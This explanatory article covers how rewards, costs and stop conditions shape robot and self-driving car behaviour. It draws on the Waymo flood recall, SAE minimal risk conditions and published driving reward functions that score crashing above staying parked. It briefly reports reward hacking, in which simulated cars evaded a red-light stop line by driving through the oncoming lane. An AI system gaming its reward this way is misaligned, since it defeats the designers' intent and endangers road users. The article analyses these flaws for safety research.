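# Objectives and stop conditions for robots and self-driving vehicles

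## What an objective and a stop condition are

Engineers give each robot or self-driving vehicle an objective, which is a quantity such as journey time or parcels delivered that they build or train the machine to minimise or maximise. They also give it stop conditions, which are stated circumstances in which it must stop its task. An objective ranks the things the machine could do next, so a large enough gain on one count can make up for a loss on another. A stop condition is a yes-or-no test, and if the answer is yes, the machine must stop regardless of the ranking.

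A delivery vehicle might be scored only on how many minutes each delivery takes, with fewer minutes being better. If it came to a flooded road where driving through would take ten minutes, the detour twenty-five, and waiting for the water to drain most of a day, driving through would score best. The risk of stalling halfway would affect the score only as a possible delay, and the risk of hurting someone would not affect it at all. The vehicle would drive into the flood because its designers left water out of the score and wrote no stop condition for it, even though they never intended that result.

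Something that looks similar happened on 20 April 2026, when an empty car belonging to the robotaxi company Waymo met a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water it might not be able to cross and carried on at reduced speed. Nobody was hurt, as The Next Web (2026) reported, and Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. The filing describes a car that "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water, so the detection worked but did not trigger a stop. The filing leaves the cause of the defect blank, so it does not establish that the car failed for the same reason as the imaginary delivery vehicle. An objective with too much weight on progress could produce this behaviour, but so could a hand-written rule that set a cautious speed for standing water.

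Stopping doesn't always solve the problem either. Several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when San Francisco's streets flooded that November, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

### Where the objective enters

A robot or self-driving vehicle repeats a loop many times a second in which it senses its surroundings, estimates what is there and what will happen next, plans a movement, and acts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such loop in some detail. One part of the model merges camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects. A second part, a vision-language model, interprets the scene more slowly. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which are paths for the car to follow over the next moments. Waymo illustrates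 the value of the slower part with a burning vehicle ahead, where the lanes beside it may be physically clear but the right decision may still be to turn round. If the estimate leaves out a danger like this, the planner cannot take it into account, however good its objective.

The objective can enter this process as a reward during training. In reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, a reward function scores each step of behaviour. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard terms. A policy is the rule that maps each situation to the probability of each possible action. The reward *R* for one step depends on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. The return *G* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run:

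*G* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ

Because chance affects every run, training tries to raise the expected return, which is the average of *G* over the runs that a policy would produce. If the delivery vehicle gets a reward of −1 for every minute on the road, an uneventful drive through the water has a return of −10 and the detour has a return of −25. Training pushes the policy towards the higher return. Once the vehicle is on the road, it no longer needs to compute the reward, because training has already built the reward's effects into the policy.

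Waymo trains its driving software partly through rewards and penalties in simulation. It does not disclose what earns them, so outsiders cannot check whether the software gains or loses points for waiting at the edge of a flood. The same is true of most of the industry.

In planning, the objective usually appears as a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The planner generates candidate trajectories, adds up the costs of each for things like delay, harsh braking and passing close to a cyclist, and chooses the one with the lowest total. It repeats this a moment later. Knox and colleagues list fitness, utility and score as other names for much the same idea in other fields. In practice, an engineer who changes a weight in a planning cost changes the next plan, whereas a change to a training reward has no effect until someone retrains the policy.

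Companies also use objectives as metrics to decide whether a new version of the software is better than the old one. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated "Critic" that examines driving for safety, legality, smooth turning, and comfortable braking. Before releasing a major update, the company also applies twelve acceptance criteria, which it introduced in *Safe to Deploy* (2025). If no criterion covers standing water, a version that has become worse at handling it can still pass.

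In all these places, a reward function fails to account for any outcome that its designers left out. Knox and colleagues list many things that a score for driving might have to include, among them progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside. The designer has to find every item, put a number on it and combine the numbers into one score. The difficulty of doing this is the main reason for having stop conditions that do not depend on the score.

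### What a stop condition can refer to

A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm, such as water across the road. The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. An incident is an event that has already happened, such as a collision. A machine can be good at avoiding hazards but poor at detecting incidents. For example, a robotaxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and then dragged her while pulling over.

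Lawmakers usually define incidents for reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a January 2026 discussion draft, covers crashes that involve a death, an injury requiring transport to hospital, an airbag deployment, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user being hit, a police report or a tow truck. The driving system must also have been active at some point between thirty seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. This list works for a database, but a car could not use all of it as a stop condition because the police report and the tow truck come after the crash.

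A stop condition can also refer to the operational design domain. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the standards body SAE International publishes as J3016, defines this domain as the conditions in which a system is designed to work. They may include weather, geography, time of day and type of road. One of its examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Waymo's interim fix after the San Antonio flood restricted this domain. According to the NHTSA filing, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This makes the dangerous choice rarer but doesn't change how the car would rank it.

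### Three kinds of stop

The policy itself produces some stops. A car stops at a red light because the trajectory that ends at the line scores higher than the others available. Most stops in ordinary driving probably work this way, so their quality depends on the objective. For example, the delivery vehicle would stop for water only if stopping saved time.

A protective stop comes from a separate safety system, which does not weigh the stop against lost time. Waymo has a component that could play this role, an onboard validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says the layer acts as a "hard backstop" when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, but does not specify whether the car then stops or takes another path. The protection such a layer adds depends on what it checks and what information it receives. A check confined to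 collisions and traffic law could let a car into an empty flooded lane. Waymo describes the layer as separate, yet the model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If both rely on the same picture of the road, the layer could miss a bad trajectory caused by an error in that picture. This is an inference from the published outline, not a known fault.

J3016 calls a cruder protective stop a "failure mitigation strategy". The vehicle itself, rather than its automated driving system, makes a controlled stop in its path because something has incapacitated the driving system or a human who was supposed to take over has not done so.

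The remaining kind of stop is one that a person commands. On a factory robot, this is the emergency stop, which overrides the machine's other functions. A passenger in a driverless car has less direct control. The U.S. House of Representatives draft would require driverless passenger vehicles to give an occupant a way to order a safe stop and then get out safely. The passenger decides to end the trip, but the software still drives and chooses where to stop, so a defect in how it chooses stopping places would affect this kind of stop too.

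### Machines that cannot simply stop

A floor-cleaning robot can nearly always stop safely, because it stands still when its power is cut. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit by the traffic behind it. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a walking robot that loses power may topple onto someone next to it. The car, the drone and the walking robot have to keep operating until they can stop safely.

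Engineers call the first sort of design fail-safe and the second fail-operational, though they have used both words loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the conflicting usage and proposed stricter definitions. They start from the safe state, a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. What then matters is how the system behaves after a particular fault or combination of faults:

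| Behaviour after the fault | Does the system still do its job? | Is it in a safe state? |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes, at full normal performance | Yes |
| Fail-degraded | Yes, at reduced performance | Yes |
| Fail-safe | No, it has moved to a defined condition | Yes |
| Fail-unsafe | Either way | No |

Their steering example shows why the label applies to a particular fault at a particular level of the system, not to a whole machine. Two electric motors steer a car's wheels. One develops a fault and stops applying force, so that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the steering force the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply only part of that force but enough to drive safely. If it can't supply even that much, the car is in danger even though the faulty motor failed safely.

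Many other authors apply "fail-operational" to any system that keeps enough of its function to reach a safe state, even at reduced performance. This looser sense is often the useful one for stopping. A car with a fault needs brakes, steering, power and some view of the road only until it is out of the way, not for the rest of its trip, and the fault may have disabled one of these. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach its stopping place.

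### The minimal risk condition

The stopped state at the end of this process is usually called the minimal risk condition. SAE International defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle, "in order to reduce the risk of a crash", when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The vehicle reaches this state through a fallback, which is triggered by a failure that impairs the driving or by leaving the operational design domain. A car that has hit someone fits the definition's broader phrase about trips that should not be continued, but it meets neither trigger if all its parts still work and it is still on its permitted roads.

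Under the definition, a minimal risk condition is a stable stop that reduces risk, though not necessarily to the lowest level available, despite the word "minimal". According to a note to the definition, the vehicle may simply stop in its current path or may do more, such as leave the active lanes or return to its depot, depending on the failure and the circumstances. Stolte and colleagues therefore observe that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe, since the remaining risk may still be unacceptable. The definition also refers specifically to crashes. In *Minimal risk condition* (2023), the British standards body BSI refers instead to "a collision or other loss", which would more clearly cover a car filling with water.

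The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), objected that J3016 describes the stop a system can attain but not the stop one should expect of it. Suppose a deer strike destroys a car's sensors, and the car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. But the shoulder is there and the car can still move, so Smith would say the driving system has failed, even if stopping in the lane was sensible once the sensors were gone. The same stop would not be a failure if the driveshaft had broken in heavy traffic, because no driving system could have reached the shoulder.

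Smith worries that without this distinction the definition becomes circular. J3016 separates Level 3 systems, which rely on a human to take over, from Level 4 systems, which must reach a minimal risk condition by themselves. If any stop a system manages counts as its minimal risk condition, then every system that can stop qualifies for Level 4. Smith concedes that his own version needs a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and that this line is hard to draw. It is unclear, for example, whether a brake actuator is part of the driving system. SAE International can fairly reply that it wrote J3016 as a descriptive vocabulary, not a set of requirements.

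That defence gets weaker as lawmakers adopt the vocabulary. The U.S. House of Representatives draft copies the definition almost word for word and lists reaching such a condition safely among the abilities a manufacturer must demonstrate. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules chose the more modest term "mitigated risk condition" for its automated driving regulation, No. 185, adopted in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but the new term does not settle where the vehicle should stop. Two months before the adoption, SAE's proposal *ADS* (2026) pointed out that the draft regulation did not require a report when a vehicle reached its stopped condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place to stop.

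## How rewards for speed make carrying on the better choice

Rules about where a vehicle should stop matter only if it stops at all. When the vehicle decides whether to stop based on a score, that decision can depend on two or three numbers that someone chose for the reward function.

### The price of a collision

Suppose a car earns a reward *r* for every kilometre it drives, loses a penalty *C* whenever it crashes, and gets zero for staying parked. If it crashes once every *D* kilometres on average, it earns *rD* between crashes and then loses *C*. Driving therefore scores better than staying parked whenever

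*D* > *C* / *r*

With a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of 50 per crash, a car breaks even at one crash every 50 km. A car that crashed every 60 km would therefore score higher by driving than by staying parked.

The car receives a reward of 1 for every kilometre it drives but a penalty of 50 only when it crashes, so the accumulated reward can outweigh the penalty. An engineer who doubles the reward for distance, perhaps because the car is sluggish, also doubles the crash risk per kilometre up to which carrying on scores better than stopping, even if the penalty stays the same.

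The break-even point is the level of crash risk the reward tolerates, and it doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. Arriving without a crash scores higher still, so training favours safe driving wherever it takes no extra time. The tolerance starts to matter when driving safely makes the trip slower.

### The price of waiting

Now suppose the car has stopped behind something it can't see past, and the way will be clear in *T* seconds. The objective charges *w* for each second of delay, so waiting costs *wT*. Going ahead at once costs no time but brings a probability *q* of a crash, so its expected cost is *qC*. The policy with the highest expected return goes ahead whenever

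*q* < *wT* / *C*

If a car loses 0.1 points for each second it waits and 100 points for a crash, carrying on scores better on average than waiting 60 seconds whenever the chance of a crash is below 6%.

The longer the wait, the higher the risk of a crash must be before stopping scores better than carrying on. The threshold is 60% for a ten-minute wait, and at 1,000 seconds (just under 17 minutes) the delay reduces the total reward as much as a certain crash would. So this kind of objective works worst when nobody knows how long a stop will last, such as at a flooded road.

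If a crash also ends the run, the car loses the reward *V* that the rest of the trip would have brought, and the threshold falls to *wT* / (*C* + *V*). A *V* of 100 would halve the threshold from 6% to 3%. This protection weakens as the car nears its destination, because less of the trip's reward remains to be lost.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, warn of the same failure when a stationary obstacle blocks a car's path. The car might crash into the obstacle rather than wait, because the penalties for lack of progress can add up to more than the penalty for a collision. They base this on argument rather than experiment, but some of the rewards they reviewed do penalise a speed of zero.

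Waiting can lower a robot's score even if its reward function contains no penalty for time. Most learning algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor slightly below 1 for every step until it arrives. With a factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a ten-second wait reduces the value of all later rewards to 37% of what it would have been. Suppose the destination lies just past the hazard, and the reward is 100 for reaching it and −100 for a crash. Going ahead at once then scores better than waiting at any crash probability below about 32%. With a factor of 0.999, the threshold is about 5%.

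### What Knox and colleagues found

Knox and colleagues tested published reward functions for this sort of flaw. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, the newest from 2020, and studied ten of them closely. This took a lot of correspondence, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

Nine of the ten reward functions allowed a comparison between a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the higher return to the crash, though presumably everyone involved would prefer the parked car. The table shows the returns the researchers calculated for four of the nine.

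| Reward function | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout driving, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Junction crossing, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The 2017 reward, which came with the open-source driving simulator CARLA, gave one point per metre. A car wrecked halfway had earned 500 points, and it lost 0.00002 for the damage and 2 for leaving its lane. In the 2020 system, the parked car lost points because the reward penalised any gap between actual and desired speed. On the researchers' assumptions, a car standing still lost about 10 points a second overall, so in five seconds it lost as much as the 50-point penalty for a collision.

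Only two reward functions preferred the parked car. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, which is the share of successful trips, *p*, at which driving scores exactly as well as staying parked:

*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(arrives) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crashes)

The ratio *p* / (1 − *p*) gives the number of successful trips for each crash. Since the crash happens halfway, the distance per collision is

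(*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × length of the trip

For the junction-crossing reward, *p* is 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward tolerates a collision every 0.11 km. The other reward comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving among pedestrians, and tolerates one every 1.02 km.

The researchers compared these distances with the record of American drivers aged 16 and 17, and assumed that being drunk would make such drivers 37 times as likely to crash. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of the drunk teenager. Even under LeTS-Drive, the strictest, a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often would have been acceptable. These figures imply that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision, so a car earning 1 point per kilometre would need a collision penalty of about 2,000 points to match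 the teenager drunk and about 75,000 to match the teenager sober.

These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, and one of the nine systems was built for a racing game. The calculations also leave out discounting, although nearly all the systems used it in training. The figures show which behavior the reward functions, as written, score higher, and don't measure how the trained cars drove.

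The weights probably came out this way because designers chose them by trial and error. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the policy drove acceptably. A penalty set this way reflects what helped a particular algorithm learn, and the designers may never have considered whether it matched how bad a crash would be. Designers could catch some of these errors before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes software that searches a model of the car and its reward for violations of stated rules, such as that no reward should increase once a situation has become unsafe.

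### Proxies for progress

A passenger mainly wants to arrive, but a reward given only on arrival provides a learning algorithm with little feedback during the trip. Designers therefore reward things that happen along the way. Abouelazm and colleagues found rewards for distance, speed, acceleration and overtaking, and penalties for missing a target speed or for each moment that passes. These are all proxies that usually correlate with progress but aren't what the passenger wants.

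Proxy rewards tend to fail when a car ought to slow down or stop. A speed reward gives nothing to a stationary car, whatever its reason for stopping. Many designs use the speed limit as the target speed, so they penalise a car that slows down for bad weather or heavy traffic. Some reward the same progress twice. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, rewards both distance and speed, so a waiting car earns neither reward.

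Overtaking is an even looser proxy, because a commuter gains nothing from being three cars further up the queue. In a race, gaining places is part of the goal, and *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) records that the racing agent GT Sophy has a reward for it. But one highway driving system in the survey by Knox and colleagues also earned 0.5 points for each overtake, and lost 0.25 for each lane change and 10 for a collision. If every overtake took one lane change, forty of them would offset the penalty for a collision.

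Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues confidently identified it in 13 of the 19 papers. They recommend methods that provably leave the best policy unchanged. The best-known method, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, assigns each situation a potential, such as the distance covered so far. The car gains points when the potential rises and loses them when it falls, and the potential returns to zero when the run ends. A car that crashes halfway therefore loses all the points it gained for getting there. Under the 2017 CARLA reward, it keeps those points, which is why the crash scored 501. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed a guarantee that the best policy would stay the same.

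### Whether newer rewards are stricter

Some later rewards are better designed, but many still penalize crashes too lightly. In *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) state their principle as "the higher the speed, the higher the reward". Their car earns up to 4 points per step for driving fast and loses 50 in a collision. If it collects the full reward at every 0.1-second step, 1.25 seconds of fast driving offsets the collision penalty. The team relied on a separate safety guard to override risky actions, and the car had no collisions in simulation with the guard in place. A policy trained without such a mechanism drove slightly faster and had a collision rate of 27.5% even after training, though imperfect learning may explain part of that.

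*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for arriving and penalties of 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, a car that hit five pedestrians for every three arrivals would score the same as one that stayed parked, though the system may have protections other than the reward.

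Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) removed most of the proxies in *CaRL*. Their car earns one point for each percent of the route it completes, with reductions for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the run and subtracts one more point. They kept that penalty small so that training would not punish the car for starting to drive. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the points for the rest of the route, which come to 50 at the halfway mark but only 2 when 2% is left. With this reward too, a car that crashes halfway scores higher (about 49) than one that stays parked (0).

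Under the reward described in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), staying parked does score better than driving if the car crashes often enough. At the "careful-driver" setting, the car earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 3 points for a collision, plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. A parked car scores close to zero, because the small time penalty applies only when the car is moving or accelerating. A crash at 10 metres per second loses 4 points, so by the indifference formula, driving and staying parked score equally at about four successful trips per crash. A trip lasts at most 20 seconds and covers up to 200 metres at that speed, so the break-even rate is roughly one collision every 0.9 km. The 2019 LeTS-Drive reward was about as strict.

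*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. Any stretch with a collision scores −5, regardless of how much progress the car made, with no credit for what might follow. In other stretches, the reward is progress multiplied by factors for qualities such as comfort and time to collision. These factors never fall below 0.1, so a car still earns some reward for progress when it drives badly, but none when it waits. Extra penalties for near-critical situations may correct this in the worst cases.

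A lenient reward can still produce a policy that rarely crashes, because careful driving often sacrifices little reward in simulated traffic. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites the example of Gigaflow, a training system in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. Its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. Both Sisask et al. and Rowe et al. follow Gigaflow's reward design.

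Such results may not hold in unfamiliar traffic. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), policies that almost never caused a collision among cars that drove the same way did much worse when the other cars followed a different driving model. This happened with both a simple and a more complex reward.

Sisask and colleagues also found that their cars sometimes avoided waiting at red lights without being penalised. They inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the cars drove round it through the oncoming lane.

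### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from moving?

The obvious remedy is to raise the collision penalty, *C*. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) gives −3,000 as a typical value, though such a number means little without the rewards it is weighed against. The usual objection is that a heavy penalty teaches the car never to move. A policy early in training might crash every 100 metres. With a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of 50 per crash, it would gain 1 point and lose 500 for each kilometre driven, so it would learn to stay parked before it learned to drive.

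There is some evidence for this objection. *DriveMind* (2025) compared several rewards and found that those with only penalties led to nearly stationary cars, while another with large safety penalties made the car drive comfortably but often too cautiously. But the stationary cars are weak support for the objection, because they had no reward for progress. They show that a reward has to include progress, and such a reward can still penalize crashing very heavily.

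A car can also get stuck for reasons unrelated to the collision penalty. Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy with an older, more complicated reward and found that on many routes the car didn't drive, because it could earn points for good position and direction while standing still. In other training runs, the car learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because it earned points for standing at red lights. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every collision-free moment among the rewards in use, which a parked car would also earn.

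Designers sometimes penalise stops. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises collisions most heavily, and its penalty for an unnecessary stop is as large as its reward for a correct one. This depends on the simulator classifying stops correctly. If its list of necessary stops included red lights and pedestrian crossings but not standing water, it would penalise a car for stopping at a flood.

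Knox and colleagues reply to the objection by distinguishing the objective the car should end up with from the rewards that help it learn. A penalty small enough to get an untrained car moving becomes too small as the car improves, so no fixed lenient value is right. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. If the car still doesn't drive at that point, staying put may be the right choice, as it may be for a person in a severe storm.

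This reply seems right in principle, but the researchers left it to later work to show that it works in practice. The first suggestion has become feasible. In *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with a model trained on human driving and improved it with reinforcement learning. Yet their reward still gave 10 points for arriving and deducted only 5 for a collision, although they used a separate optimiser to keep the car within safety constraints.

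Choosing the right value for the penalty is a further problem. Knox and colleagues propose putting a monetary value on the gains and losses of everyone affected. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If, for illustration, a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a one-minute wait costs about 33 cents. By the waiting formula, going ahead would be worthwhile only if the risk of killing someone were below about one in 35 million. A full calculation would include injuries, damage and delays to other people, but the result would still be very far from 6%.

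### What companies disclose

All the reward functions above come from research, and most were used to train cars only in simulation. They show that a reward for progress can make a dangerous choice score best, but not that any commercial vehicle has such a reward. Waymo's undisclosed rewards, for instance, could include far heavier collision penalties, or the company could rely on constraints that no amount of progress can outweigh.

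The reward from Rowe and colleagues is probably the closest of these to a company disclosure, because three of the authors list an affiliation with Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. The paper gives every term and weight of the reward used in a research simulator, but it doesn't say whether Torc uses anything similar in its trucks.

Outsiders might be able to estimate a car's priorities from its behaviour instead. *Ethics2vec* (2025) tests this on ten control rules for a simulated car that has four hours to travel 250 km. The method uses the car's driving under each rule to calculate how much extra accident risk the rule allows in return for a lower risk of being late. Doing this for a robotaxi would require many recordings of comparable situations and a credible estimate of the crash risk in each, and the company holds most of that data.

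## Why a penalty for crashing does not make a machine stop afterwards

A collision penalty works before a crash, by lowering the score of risky driving. After a crash, the car must either stop or drive on, and the penalty it has just received usually doesn't affect that choice.

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and hits something with 5 km of its trip left. It had earned *B* points before the crash, and it loses a penalty *C* for the crash itself. Its return then depends on what it does next:

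*G*(drives on) = *B* − *C* + 5

*G*(stops) = *B* − *C*

Driving on scores 5 points higher than stopping whether the penalty was 50 or 50 million, because nothing the car does after the crash can change the penalty. The penalty doesn't affect a planner's choice either, because all the paths it compares start after the collision.

The size of the penalty matters again if driving on could cause another collision. If the probability of one is *q*, driving on gains 5 − *qC* on average, so with a penalty *C* of 50, stopping scores better once *q* is above 10%. But the penalty only applies to harm that counts as a new collision. If someone is trapped under the car and only the first contact counts, dragging them does not lower the score.

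In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), simulated cars get 1 point for reaching a goal and lose 0.75 for each collision, and the run continues after a collision. A car that has collided once ends on −0.75 if it stops and 0.25 if it reaches the goal without another collision. Ignoring discounting, it would do better to drive on even if it were certain to collide once more on the way to the goal, because it would then end on −0.5. The team built these cars as background traffic for testing other systems, not to drive real vehicles.

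Abouelazm and colleagues cite twelve works that use the simplest safety reward, a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. Other designs in their review scale the penalty with the damage, the speed at impact or what the car hit. That makes *C* a better measure of the harm, but *C* still appears in both sums above. Some designs also penalise closeness to other vehicles at every step. After a crash, this could favour leaving, because a car resting against the one it hit would keep losing points until it drove away.

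### Penalties that continue and rewards that end

A designer can change the choice by penalising the car for every second it keeps moving after the collision. Suppose the car in the example loses *k* points per second. At 10 metres per second, the last 5 km take 500 seconds, so stopping scores better whenever *k* is above 0.01. A penalty of 0.02 points a second is therefore enough to make stopping the better choice, while a single penalty of 50 million points for the crash is not.

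How a car behaves after a crash depends heavily on what ends the penalty. If the car loses points while it touches the person it hit, it can end the loss by driving over them. If it loses points while it blocks a lane, it can end the loss by leaving the scene. Penalizing movement after the crash avoids both problems, although a car that has stopped on a railway crossing does need to move.

Another option is to add a flag that switches on at the collision and cancels all progress reward from then on. Driving on and stopping then both return *B* − *C*, so the designer also needs a small penalty for moving or a small reward for staying put to make stopping the better choice. The policy must also be able to observe the flag. The cars that Cornelisse and colleagues trained receive information only about the current moment, so they can't respond to a crash two seconds ago unless their current input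 records it.

The flag also deters crashes, as ending the run does in the reward from Jaeger and colleagues. But if runs end at a collision, the policy gets no practice at stopping afterwards.

### Runs that end at the crash

Ending the run at a collision is very common. A collision ended the run in eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely. One exception was the racing game, where a run ended if the car stopped making progress, left the road or went the wrong way. The other was a driving system whose runs had no end condition.

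Several open-source environments work this way as well:

- highway-env, a simple motorway simulator, ends an episode (its term for a run) when the car crashes.
- According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, that driving simulator by default ends an episode when the car hits a vehicle, an obstacle or a person.
- URBAN-SIM's *Termination Conditions* gives the settings for a small wheeled robot, which include a collision as an end condition.
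- Safety-Gymnasium ends the episode when its four-legged robot, Ant, falls headfirst.

Some planners have the same limitation when they look ahead. The planner in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulates possible futures and ends each simulation if a collision occurs, so it can't compare stopping after a collision with driving another kilometre.

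A policy trained in such an environment never receives a reward for anything it does after a crash, so it doesn't learn whether to stop or drive on. Its behaviour after a real crash depends on how it generalises. If the road ahead looks clear, it will probably do what it does on any other clear road, though this is an inference, not a measured result.

Ending the run can also encourage crashing. highway-env's *Rewards* says that the simulator forbids negative rewards because a car might otherwise crash to end the run early. The 2019 roundabout reward in the survey by Knox and colleagues had this flaw. A car that stood still for the full 50 seconds lost 50 points, while a car that crashed lost 10 points and its run ended. A car with no way forward would therefore have scored about 40 points more by crashing at once.

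SafeMetaDriveEnv, MetaDrive's variant for safety research, continues the episode after the car hits a vehicle or an object. Its developers wanted to study very dangerous environments, where ending every run at a crash would make training too hard to complete. But continuing the episode doesn't train a car to stop if progress still earns points. MetaDrive's default reward is 1 point per metre and its default crash penalty is 5 points, so if the safety variant keeps these values, driving 5 more metres offsets the penalty.

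### Crashes and time limits

Simulated runs also end because time runs out, and a learning algorithm has to treat this differently from a crash. Many algorithms estimate the value of each situation, meaning the future reward that the policy can expect from there. They update the estimate for one step towards a target, which in simplified form is:

target = reward for this step + *γ* × estimated value of the next situation

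Here *γ* is the discount factor. Gymnasium is a standard programming interface between simulators and learning algorithms. In its documentation, *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes two ways a run can end. Termination means the run reached a true end state, such as success or a fall. No more rewards follow, so the target is only the last reward. Truncation means something outside the task, usually a time limit, cut the run short. The car could have continued, so the target still includes the estimated value of the next situation.

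Suppose a car is driving normally, with an estimated future reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.99. If the episode reaches its time limit, the training target should include 39.6 points for the driving that would have followed. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a termination leaves those points out and learns a value near zero for an ordinary stretch of road. The opposite error, treating a crash as a time limit, makes crashes seem less bad than they are. If the penalty for a crash is 50 points, the algorithm might add back the same 39.6 points, because it has no data on what follows a crash and may value the scene like ordinary driving. The net penalty would then be about 10 points instead of 50.

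These mistakes used to be easy to make because older versions of the interface reported both endings with a single "done" signal. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* says that much tutorial code got this wrong. The interface now reports the two endings separately. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* adds that some tasks do have a fixed duration, and that in those tasks the policy should be able to observe how much time is left.

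Neither termination nor truncation suits a crash in which someone may be hurt. Termination sets the value of everything afterwards to zero, and truncation estimates that value as if the trip could have continued. The car's actions in the next few seconds can matter as much as the impact, and a policy can learn this only if the run continues after the crash and the reward depends on those actions.

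### What the CARLA score rewards

Researchers also use scores to compare finished systems, and the best-known public score for simulated driving comes from the CARLA Leaderboard. For each route, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction factor. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the factor starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60 and hitting a static object by 0.65. The run continues after a collision, but it ends if the system takes no action for 180 seconds.

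With this score too, the penalty for a collision does not depend on what the car does next. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score whether the car then stops or drives on, so only the rest of the route and any further infractions affect which choice scores higher.

On long routes, the further infractions could matter so much that stopping early scored best. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when this happens. Let *I* be the factor by which a car's infractions shrink its score per kilometre on average, *L* the length of the route in kilometres and *x* the fraction completed. The expected score is roughly

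100 × *x* × *I*^(*xL*)

The score peaks after −1 / ln(*I*) kilometres. The paper's own model had an *I* of about 0.43, so its score would peak at 1.18 km on routes of about 10 km. Any car with an *I* below 0.907 would score highest by not finishing the route.

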